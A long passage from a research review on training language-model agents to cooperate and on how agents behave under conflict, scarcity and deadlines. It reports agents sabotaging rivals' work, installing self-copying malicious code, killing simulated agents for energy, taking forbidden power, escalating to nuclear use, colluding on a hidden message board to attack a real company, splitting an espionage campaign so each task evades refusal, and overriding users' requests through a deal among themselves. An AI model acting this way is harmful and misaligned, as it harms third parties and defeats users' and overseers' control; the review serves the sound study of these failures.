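The most direct experiment is by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), who used reinforcement learning to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google language model, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave the two actions neutral names so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" couldn't influence the model's choices. In one part of the study, they first rewarded the model for its own points, and it developed a selfish strategy. They then switched to a moral reward.

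They based their moral rewards on two schools of ethics. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it breaks a rule, and the rule here is not to defect against a partner that has just cooperated:

deontological reward = −ξ for breaking the rule, otherwise 0,

where ξ is the size of the penalty. Utilitarian ethics judges an action by its consequences for everyone:

utilitarian reward = agent's points + partner's points.

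The table applies these rewards to the payoffs used earlier and assumes that the partner repeats its last move.

| Reward | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Deontological | 0 / −ξ | 0 / 0 |
| Utilitarian | 6 / 4 | 4 / 2 |

The two moral rewards train different behaviour. The utilitarian reward is 2 points higher when the agent cooperates, whatever its partner does, so it also trains the agent not to retaliate. That would leave the agent as exploitable as Lerer and Peysakhovich's pure cooperator.

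The deontological reward is the same for cooperating and defecting once the partner has defected. A selfish agent's habit of defecting against defectors can therefore survive, unless training in other situations, which updates the same weights, or the penalty for moving away from the reference model changes it. Two agents that always defect against each other never break the rule, so they receive the highest possible deontological reward. If the selfish phase ends in mutual defection, the moral phase may give the agents little incentive to change. One agent would have to try cooperating, and its partner would have to respond, before the penalty for breaking the rule could apply.

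Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could turn the selfish model towards cooperation, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games. They call this change "unlearning", which they define as giving priority to different principles without removing the model's knowledge of the old strategy.

The experiment can't establish whether training removed the selfish strategy or only suppressed it. Telling the two apart would require a third stage, in which the researchers reward the model for its own points again and measure how quickly defection returns. Tennant and colleagues do not appear to have run one. They would also have needed a second copy of Gemma, given the moral training without the selfish phase, as a control.

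### Models that train on their own score

The control is essential because cooperative language models can learn to be greedy without first being trained to be selfish. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent only for its own points. The models tended to cooperate at first, but in all three games their average rewards fell to the level that greedy players earn.

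One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its name removed and its actions labelled A and B. In another, two agents divided hats, books and balls worth 1 or 10 points each. Each agent proposed how many of each item it wanted, and if their combined requests for an item exceeded the supply, each received a share proportional to its request.

Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 points each to the first agent and 1 to the second, and ten books, for which the values are reversed. Not counting the balls, each agent earns 100 points if both ask only for the items they value most. If one agent asks for everything, it also gets half of the items its partner values most, so it earns 105 and its partner earns 50. If both ask for everything, they earn 55 each. Training on an agent's own points rewards greed even though it adds only 5 points and takes 50 from its partner. In the third game, Trust-and-Split,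 the agents also exchange messages, and the models still became greedy.

Piche and colleagues point out that this outcome can arise without any developer wanting it, because different agents are each trained on their own objective. Some of the greedy models could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which cooperated too readily when set to low reasoning effort.

Anyone who runs the missing third stage on Gemma should therefore expect both copies to start defecting eventually, and would have to compare how quickly each does. Piche and colleagues' models may also have kept their cooperative strategy, since the fall in rewards shows only that they stopped using it.

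Piche and colleagues prevented the slide into greed with a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. The new method replaces the agent's advantage A₁ at step t with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor, β sets how strongly the partner's result counts, and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The partner's gain counts in favour of an action if the agent has recently done well, and against it if the agent has done badly.

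For example, take β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and an action that lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3. If the agent did 2 points better than expected in the previous step, the action's weight is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 3.86, so training makes the action more likely. If the agent did 2 points worse than expected, the weight is −5.86, so training makes it less likely.

The trained agents cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a selfish agent against it, the selfish agent did not learn to exploit it. So the successful training kept a hostile response in the policy and made it depend on how the partner behaved.

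### Teaching a preference by example

Developers can also train a model on examples of the behavior they want. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning to produce two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. For each version, the researchers chose a formula for what the agent should value, calculated the best choices under that formula in three simple economic games, and trained the model on those choices and the reasoning behind them. The original model had cooperated more than its payoffs justified and responded little when the payoffs changed.

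The "rational" version values only its own payoff. The "moral" version also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. In its simplest form, this preference is

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if both players made the same choice,

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the moral question. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and exploiting it is worth 4 − 3κ. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1. Cooperation is the better choice in both cases once κ exceeds 1/3.

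A small set of artificial examples was enough to shift the model's behaviour in either direction. Cooperation that comes from a developer's general training can therefore be easy to change, at least in games like these.

Lu and colleagues then had the agents set prices for two competing firms, a task that was not in the training data. As in the earlier pricing simulations, cooperation means higher prices for customers. They compared the agents' prices with the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more by changing its own price. They used one prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion and another that stressed competition.

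| Agent | Prompt encouraging collusion | Prompt stressing competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Highest prices, near monopoly level | Slightly above the competitive level |
| Rational version | Moderately above the competitive level | At the competitive level |
| Moral version | Lowest of the three, still above the competitive level | Well below the competitive level |

All three agents set different prices when the prompt changed, even though their weights were fixed. The original model's prices changed most and the moral version's least. A different prompt still brought out some collusion, so fine-tuning had weakened it without removing it.

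It isn't clear what the moral version learned. If both firms charge the same price, their profits are highest at the monopoly price, so the moral formula should push prices up if it counts only the firms. But the moral version charged less than the others. It may have counted the customers too, or picked up a broader idea of fair dealing from the moral reasoning in its examples. Either would be a wider change than learning to cooperate with the other player, but it would also mean that the formula doesn't predict what the agent will do in a new setting.

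### Does the principle transfer, or just the habit?

The transfer to four other games that Tennant and colleagues found could mean that the model had changed its priorities, or it could have occurred because the new games looked much like the old one. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) argues that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it difficult to prove that the model had generalised.

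A good test would use games in which the principle and the habit lead to different choices. The three games from the earlier experiment with varied partners can serve as examples. This table gives the two players' combined points, again assuming that the partner repeats its last move.

| Game | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect | Utilitarian choice |
|---|---|---|---|
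| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 / 5 | 5 / 2 | Always cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | 8 / 2 | 2 / 4 | Copy the partner |
| Chicken | 6 / 7 | 7 / 0 | Do the opposite of the partner |

A model that has only learned to cooperate will make the wrong choice by utilitarian standards against a defector in Stag Hunt and against a cooperator in Chicken. Testers who only counted how often it cooperated might mistake this for successful moral transfer. But the right choices in Stag Hunt and Chicken also earn a selfish agent the most against these partners, so making them doesn't rule out selfishness. A model would have to make the utilitarian choices in all three games, with the action names shuffled, to show that it was following the utilitarian principle.

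An and Du tried more varied training, using 680 moral scenarios with two possible actions each. They had Claude Sonnet 4 identify which action best fit each of three ethical frameworks, then trained Qwen-3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with rewards for both its choice and its reasoning. On scenarios not used in training, its alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for deontology.

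If the scores are read as percentages, they exaggerate how much the model's choices changed. The researchers first measure how well the choices match each framework, then apply a softmax to the three results, which can magnify small differences. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, a model that matched all three frameworks at 0.5 would score 0.33 on each. If its match with one framework rose to 0.7, its score on that framework would rise to 0.79. The test scenarios came from the same collection as the training scenarios and had the same two-choice format, so An and Du's test only partly answers their own objection. None of the scenarios involved another agent that could retaliate or be harmed during play.

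In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) tested whether training on a game changes a model's choices in stories. He trained larger models, with 8 to 27 billion weights, on the Prisoner's Dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner. Some received only their own points as a reward, some also received a moral reward for their actions, and others received a reward for their moral reasoning. He then gave the models 30 stories about topics such as deception, corruption and allocating scarce resources, and scored their choices for harm and similar faults, with lower scores being better.

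| Training | Gemma, 27 billion weights | Gemma, 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Own points | 0.046 | 0.083 |
| Points and moral reward for actions | 0.035 | 0.072 |
| Points and reward for moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.067 |

With moral rewards, the larger model made slightly better choices and the smaller model slightly worse ones, but such small differences over 30 stories are weak evidence of any change. On a separate set of yes-or-no moral questions, both kinds of moral training lowered the larger model's accuracy from 78% to 66.5%. The morally trained agents were better, though not fully successful, at resisting Singh's instructions to play another role.

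The models trained on their own points did not clearly become more selfish in the stories. However, their training partner played tit-for-tat, and an agent that plans ahead earns more points by cooperating with that strategy, so training on points alone may have taught these models to cooperate.

Another problem with rewarding moral reasoning is that a model may learn to write what the judge scores highly without acting differently. Singh used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge and did not check its scores against human judgments. In a comparison with a 2-billion-parameter model, the judge's scores barely varied, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Singh suggests that small models may learn to express moral reasons before they learn to act on them.

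*Pedagogical Games* (2026) provides the best evidence that what a language model learns from games can carry over to quite different situations. The study fine-tuned a model only on games described in numbers, with no moral language. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. Surface similarity is a poor explanation for that result, because the games and the test environments had so little in common.

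However, the improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common fund that grows and is then shared equally. If four agents take part and the fund doubles, an agent that contributes 1 point gets back only half a point, while the group as a whole gains 1. Training on games between two partners who can reciprocate did not have the same effect. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard game of that kind, so this result gives reason to doubt how far the effects of Tennant and colleagues' training would generalize.

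The difference may arise because an agent in a two-player game can do well with a rule such as copying its partner's last move, which is useless when there is no partner to copy. In a public goods game, the agent has to respond to a loss that falls on a whole group, which is closer to what harmful actions in other settings have in common. *Pedagogical Games* also found that the difficulty of the games had to match the model's ability.

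A reduction of "up to 35%" would still leave at least 65 of every 100 harmful actions. It also matters whether the model took fewer actions of every kind, because an agent that becomes passive does less harm even if its values haven't changed.

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) found that practising on a series of increasingly complex games lowered agents' payoffs by 27.4% in a public goods game where players could punish each other. This needn't mean that the agents had become more selfish, because punishment can also reduce payoffs. In another test, letting four agents exchange one word raised cooperation in a Stag Hunt from 0% to 48.3%.

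### One trained agent among untrained ones

Since words can change how an agent plays, a developer may not need to retrain every agent in a group. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team debates what to do and decides by majority vote. Each team earns 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 6 and the other loses 6. The payoffs are multiplied by 3, 5 and 10 in rounds 5, 8 and 10, which makes betrayal more tempting late in the game.

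The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games and argue for cooperation. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach its arguments to Qwen3-14B. A team of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with a trained agent raised this to 62.2% in scenarios that had not appeared in training, and a team of five trained agents reached 95.6%. Fine-tuning on general reasoning problems had little effect, as five agents trained that way cooperated in 31% of rounds.

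Most of the trained agent's influence came from what it told its teammates. When it could only announce its vote, without giving reasons, cooperation was 38%. The untrained agents' weights never changed, so they must have been able to cooperate all along, and their low rate of cooperation was due to their circumstances. After teams had settled into cooperation, the researchers replaced the trained agents with untrained ones, and some of the cooperation remained. It fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had contained one trained agent, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had contained three.

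These figures probably overstate how well cooperation lasts. Hsing and colleagues made the replacement only in teams that were already cooperating, which may have been the easier cases. The agents could also still see the outcome of the previous round. The researchers leave to future work whether the former teammates would still cooperate in a new game. Cooperation survived best in scenarios such as a pandemic, where the agents could easily find reasons to cooperate, and less well in a version that gave only the payoffs.

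The training also carried over to Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents move around a grid, gather sugar and spice, and starve if they run out of either. Most need to trade, and either side can break its promise after agreeing to a trade. Hsing and colleagues told one population of trained agents and one of untrained agents to be exploiters. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades and the untrained ones 21.6%. Among the trained agents, 85% of deaths were from old age rather than starvation, compared with 13% among the untrained.

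Sugarscape is a stronger test than another matrix game, because the instructions conflicted with the training and the agents dealt with each other in pairs. But trading is also how agents survive in Sugarscape, so a selfish agent that understood the game well would trade too. A comparison with general reasoning training might have shown whether the agents had changed morally or only played better, but it covered only the Red-Black Game. The agents also rated themselves on a scale from −1 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The trained agents started at −0.8 and rose by only 0.046. Hsing and colleagues take this as a sign of a changed disposition, but the agents still described themselves as almost entirely selfish while they traded reliably.

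Trained agents' influence spread less easily in pairs than in a team discussion. In populations told to be neutral, trades between two untrained agents succeeded 34.8% of the time when no agents were trained and 38.2% when half were. The improvement appeared mainly late in the simulation.

The researchers kept training examples in which the agent cooperated whatever its opponent did, and discarded those with a retaliatory argument. They thus tried to teach unconditional cooperation, which could matter outside these games because defectors can exploit it.

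The same channel can also spread defection. Hsing and colleagues trained an agent to argue for defecting and placed it among untrained copies of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose cooperation rate then fell from 62% to 13%. An agent that has been trained out of selfishness is therefore worth testing with a persuasive teammate. Placing the uncooperative agent among the trained cooperators, with their weights frozen, would show whether their cooperation holds up against the kind of argument that made the untrained agents defect.

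## What do language-model agents do when goals collide or resources run short?

Most of the games researchers use for fine-tuning offer an agent two moves. An agent with a command line has far more options, including deleting another agent's work. Developers train models to be helpful and harmless before release, so a released model that attacks another agent does so despite that training. In the experiments below, researchers gave agents incompatible goals, cut off their food or set a deadline, without changing the models' weights.

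### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes the most direct test, which was based on something the researchers had seen in real use. They started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). They told each copy to migrate a Python program on a fourth machine to a different target language. At first, none of the copies had any information about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

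All the tested models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals with increasing aggression. They shut other agents out of the shared machine, repeatedly stopped their programs and installed harmful code, some of which copied itself or looked like another agent's work. Nobody had asked for this behavior, which is violent conflict in the sense used here.

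Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out;
- by passivity, when all but one agent gave up;
- by truce, when all three agreed on a way out;
- without any settlement.

Most episodes with the two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, while dozens with the older models were still unresolved after four.

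The 98% figure covers only how runs ended, so it leaves out damage done earlier, such as deleted files. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that the ability to make peace doesn't simply grow with a model's other abilities, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

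In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and one reasoning trace included a warning against being "seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions. A user who had asked for TypeScript would have ended up with Rust because of a deal the agents had made among themselves.

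Using three copies of one model may have influenced both the conflict and the truce. In the study's other experiments, copies tended to make the same choices. In one project, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, and in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, all the agents defected at the same time. If one copy suspects sabotage, the others probably will too, and a copy that wants to negotiate will probably find willing partners. A truce needs all three agents, so a mixed group might reach one less often. Anthropic tested only its own models, so it is unknown how they would deal with another developer's models, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment.

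A related experiment shows that agents can harm each other without attacking anyone. Agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly flooded it with automated requests, sent 30 times per second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Training an agent not to attack others would not prevent this, because each agent was only trying to get its own jobs through.

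### When there isn't enough to survive

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses its own version of Sugarscape, the grid world in which Hsing and colleagues tested trading. Agents use energy at every step and die when they run out. They can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take what it has. The prompt gives them no goal, not even survival, but lists killing as an option.

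In the harshest test, the researchers placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still used 1 unit per step, so it would last about 20 steps, and killing the other agent could at most double that. In a separate test, they told a single agent to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area and warned it that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. The table shows the share of trials in which each model showed each behavior. For the third column, the researchers added "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt.

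| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared energy | Crossed the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |

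Five of the eight models never attacked, even when close to starving. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to a survival instinct, but the last column doesn't fit that explanation well. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but gave its energy away instead of attacking. If a general drive to survive explained both attacking and avoiding poison, the models that attacked should also have been the ones that avoided the poison.

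The samples are also small. All the percentages fit six trials per model and prompt, so GPT-4o went from attacking in five of six trials to one of six. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami don't report the same two-agent test with food available, so it is unclear how much of the aggression came from scarcity. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked in a larger simulation that did have food.

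*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) compared scarcity with plenty in 570 simulations of 11 models. In each simulation, four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, using 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden power grid that, according to the prompt, supplied hospitals and homes. Taking grid power would harm people rather than rival agents, so the experiment tests restraint in general. At the medium and high resource levels, agents started with enough power to survive without taking more.

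The rates Mohammadi and Yavari report suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash took forbidden power an average of 36 times per run under scarcity, and still about 24 times in plenty, when the agents didn't need it. They write, however, that some models took it up to 36 times per run even in plenty. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never took forbidden power at any resource level. Five of the eleven models changed their behaviour significantly with the level of resources.

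The result most relevant to suppression comes from a side experiment in which the researchers added moral instructions to the prompts of two of the worst-behaving agents. The table gives the average number of times per run that agents took forbidden power. The two approximate figures are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Plenty | Plenty, moral instructions | Scarcity | Scarcity, moral instructions |
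|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.7 | 1.8 | 31.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 24 | 2.7 | about 36 | 8.5 |

The instructions cut Qwen's violations by 91% when resources were plentiful, but by only a third when resources were scarce. Gemini's restraint held up better, though its violations still tripled under scarcity. This restraint came from a prompt, and restraint from training might be more robust.

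The timing of moral feedback also mattered. Agents with the instructions sometimes planned to take the power first and make amends later. Mohammadi and Yavari also tried a system that waited until an agent had taken forbidden power before telling it that it felt guilty, so the agent could not plan this way. Under scarcity, this reduced Qwen's violations to 6.9 per run, and to 3.9 when the agent also kept a memory of its guilt.

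In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) studied milder wrongdoing. Nine models, given no explicit goal, played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, presented either in neutral terms or as a story. In the stories, defecting meant misreporting earnings to a business partner, violating users' privacy or polluting. The models chose the moral option in these stories between 7.9% and 76.3% of the time, depending on the model. In some versions, a low payoff could end the game early, and all nine models behaved less morally in those, though the size of the effect varied widely. The survival threat helped predict how morally Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted, though less than the opponent's behaviour did, and it predicted almost nothing for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

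As a control that many such studies lack, Backmann and colleagues reworded the prompts for two models without changing the meaning, and the moral scores moved by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. By contrast, adding a moral story to the game raised GPT-4o's cooperation from 20% to 68%. The models apparently responded to the prompts' meaning, so the lower scores under a survival threat are unlikely to be due to phrasing.

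A model's instructions can matter more than scarcity. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a group of prehistoric hunter-gatherers with eight agents, all running on GPT-5-mini. Prompts made two agents selfish, two loyal to family, two willing to help those who help others, and two caring towards everyone. When food was scarce, there were a few killings. Selfish agents attacked each other, reasoning that other selfish agents were dangerous competitors who would never help them, and family-minded agents attacked selfish ones pre-emptively. Selfish agents or their descendants survived to the end in only one of the four scarce runs.

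The agents with caring prompts had the same weights and faced the same shortage but avoided such aggression, which suggests that scarcity alone doesn't make this model violent. Zhou and colleagues say that individual behaviour in the simulation follows the assigned disposition. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained to be harmless can still produce killings when a prompt makes it selfish, at least in a story about hunters.

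Even a few uncooperative agents can badly harm a group. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a shared resource. Cooperative agents sustained it for all 12 rounds without overusing it, while simulated uncooperative behaviour could make the system collapse within one to seven rounds.

### Deadlines and threats in nuclear crises

War games test whether models show restraint when the stakes are very high. The first well-known experiments with language models date from 2024. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises one by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made military and foreign-policy decisions for fictional nations. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Lamparth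 and colleagues tested models in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were more aggressive than national-security experts. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

Payne's experiment cast GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each of 21 games, both sides chose their actions simultaneously from a list of 30 that ran from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne assigned each action a score but gave the models only the descriptions. Nuclear signalling scored 125, using tactical nuclear weapons 450, threatening strategic strikes 850, and full nuclear war 1,000. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline.

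GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. A random accident built into the game turned that campaign into full nuclear war.

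The other models were less restrained even without a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4's median peak escalation was about 850 with or without one, though it never started a full nuclear war. Gemini deliberately started one once. Threats led opponents to counter-escalate more often than to comply. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from minor ones to complete surrender, at any point in the tournament. The mildest action they chose was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

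Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other features. Playing each scenario with and without its deadline would separate them. The payoffs could also explain GPT-5.2's change simply. Against other models, it was cautious in its four open-ended games and lost them all, but it won six of eight games with deadlines. When the last turn is near, a losing side has little to gain from waiting and, as in Yao and colleagues' production game, no later retaliation to fear.

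In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one of several actions in written scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. They asked each model every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers in total. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation, but the share recommending a threat to use them was 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

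To test the effect of pressure, the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The sentences always appeared together, so the increase could come from the danger to the country or from the suggestion of a strike.

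GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use when it answered a single question as an adviser, but when it played a leader in Payne's games, it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. In those games it also had a history of hostile moves to respond to, and it could win or lose. Tests based on single questions may therefore miss escalation that builds up over many turns. However, Payne's 21 games give only a rough picture of models whose choices vary from run to run. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

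### From one restrained agent to a group

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reviewed three real cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026 and concluded that restraint in a single agent often doesn't carry over to a group. This matters because developers mostly test models one at a time.

In the first, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They set up a hidden message board, where they coordinated and shared methods of attack. In its reasoning, one agent justified carrying on by noting that its peers were taking part. Anderson thinks the group made the agents' own failings worse, but also gives reasons for caution. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring and was using models with weakened refusals. Agents also probably found the message board only if they were already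 looking for ways to cheat. The group may therefore have encouraged agents whose restraint was already weak, rather than corrupting well-behaved ones.

In the second case, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code and coordinated with agents from other test runs through public code repositories. In the third, a hacking group used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into tasks that each looked harmless, then gave them to separate Claude agents. Each agent could refuse any request that looked harmful and still contribute to an attack that none of them would have carried out alone.

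The three incidents became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often groups behave worse than their members. Anderson also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did on its own. To measure whether groups are also more prone to conflict, testers would have to give the same task to a single agent and to a group, and compare how often each turns hostile.

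In these incidents, agents colluded against outsiders rather than fighting each other. This is a problem for a developer who wants to train conflict away, because more cooperative agents may fight less but collude more. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to one another. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, groups of three to eight agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents matched each other's prices even without a channel. Training agents to stick firmly to their own tasks could reduce such collusion, but stubborn pursuit of a task also caused the fight over the Python program.

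### Why do restrained models turn hostile?

The usual objection to these studies is that the models are only playing a role. A model told that it leads a nuclear power may write what such a leader would do in a thriller, and its choices would then be weak evidence of how it behaves at work. Masumori and Ikegami reject this explanation for GPT-4o because the model attacked less often when the prompt called the situation a game. That inference is doubtful, since the original prompt, with its grid and energy sources, already looked like a game. The added sentence may instead have led the model to play fair.

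*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which nine models advised a fictional country at the end of a scripted crisis. When the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer. When they presented the decision as a move in a board game, all nine answered. Jensen and colleagues also report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The weights were the same in both languages, so the restraint depended on features of the prompt unrelated to the crisis.

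Role-play explains the fight over the Python program less well, because that was ordinary coding work and the researchers had seen similar behaviour in real use. One Mythos Preview agent even wrote in its reasoning that locking the others out could harm "real colleagues", though a model's written reasoning doesn't prove what drives its actions. An agent that treats a real server as part of a game also does just as much damage to it. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation and still reached a real company.

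Another explanation is that the agents follow their instructions literally. Anthropic's agents were told to finish a migration, and sabotage helped them do so. Obedience clearly accounts for the selfish hunters, whose prompts told them to care only about themselves. It can't account for the starving agents in Masumori and Ikegami's test, which were given no goal, or for the Mythos 5 agents that disobeyed their users by accepting defeat in a contest.

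The agents may also have rediscovered hostility from their incentives, since a capable model can infer from the rules alone that attacking would benefit it. This would be enough to explain GPT-5.2's escalation under deadlines, but not why most of the starving models left each other alone when killing would have prolonged their lives too.

Finally, harmlessness training may have suppressed a hostile tendency that returned under pressure. This explanation is the hardest to test because every large language model is trained on text about war and sabotage before its harmlessness training, so none can serve as a control that was never hostile. The best available substitute is the same model before harmlessness training. The table lists one control for each explanation, using the fight over the Python program as the example.

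| Explanation | What to change | What we would expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Make the task look more like real work, or announce that it is a simulation | Sabotage becomes rarer as the setting looks more real |
| Obedience | Tell agents to stop and ask a person if their work collides with someone else's | Sabotage stops |
| Incentives | Give each agent its own copy of the program, with the rivals still present | Sabotage stops, because it no longer helps |
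| Suppressed tendency | Run the version from before harmlessness training on calm tasks and on conflicts | It attacks in both, while the released model attacks only in conflicts |

The control that gives an agent its own copy can't separate obedience from incentives, because such an agent would have no reason for sabotage whether or not it was obedient. The instruction to stop and ask is more informative, because sabotage would still help an agent finish the migration. If the earlier version and the released model both stayed peaceful on calm tasks and attacked equally often in conflicts, harmlessness training would have made no difference to this behaviour, and there would be no need to suppose it had suppressed anything. None of these studies reports such a comparison. Anthropic's comparison of older and newer models can't replace it, because those models differ in much more than their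 harmlessness training.

There is also some evidence that later training can add hostility. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete to make money, Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anthropic prevented the behaviour in Opus 4.8 rather than removing it, since that model never had the training that produced it.

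## Does behaviour that was trained away return after further training?

Developers usually keep training a model after a fault disappears, for example to teach it mathematics or tool use, and anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it further. Several research teams have tested whether old faults return after further training. They studied single models and faults such as cheating, harmful advice and careless use of tools, rather than conflict between agents. Their results are still relevant to conflict, because developers train against sabotage with the same methods and have the same trouble checking that it has gone. The main limitation is that the tests included no rival agent that could retaliate, so conflict could return in ways they wouldn't show.

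### Two deliberately faulty models

The most complete comparison is in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, by He, Jiang and colleagues. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a fault so they can study it. Most of their experiments started from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

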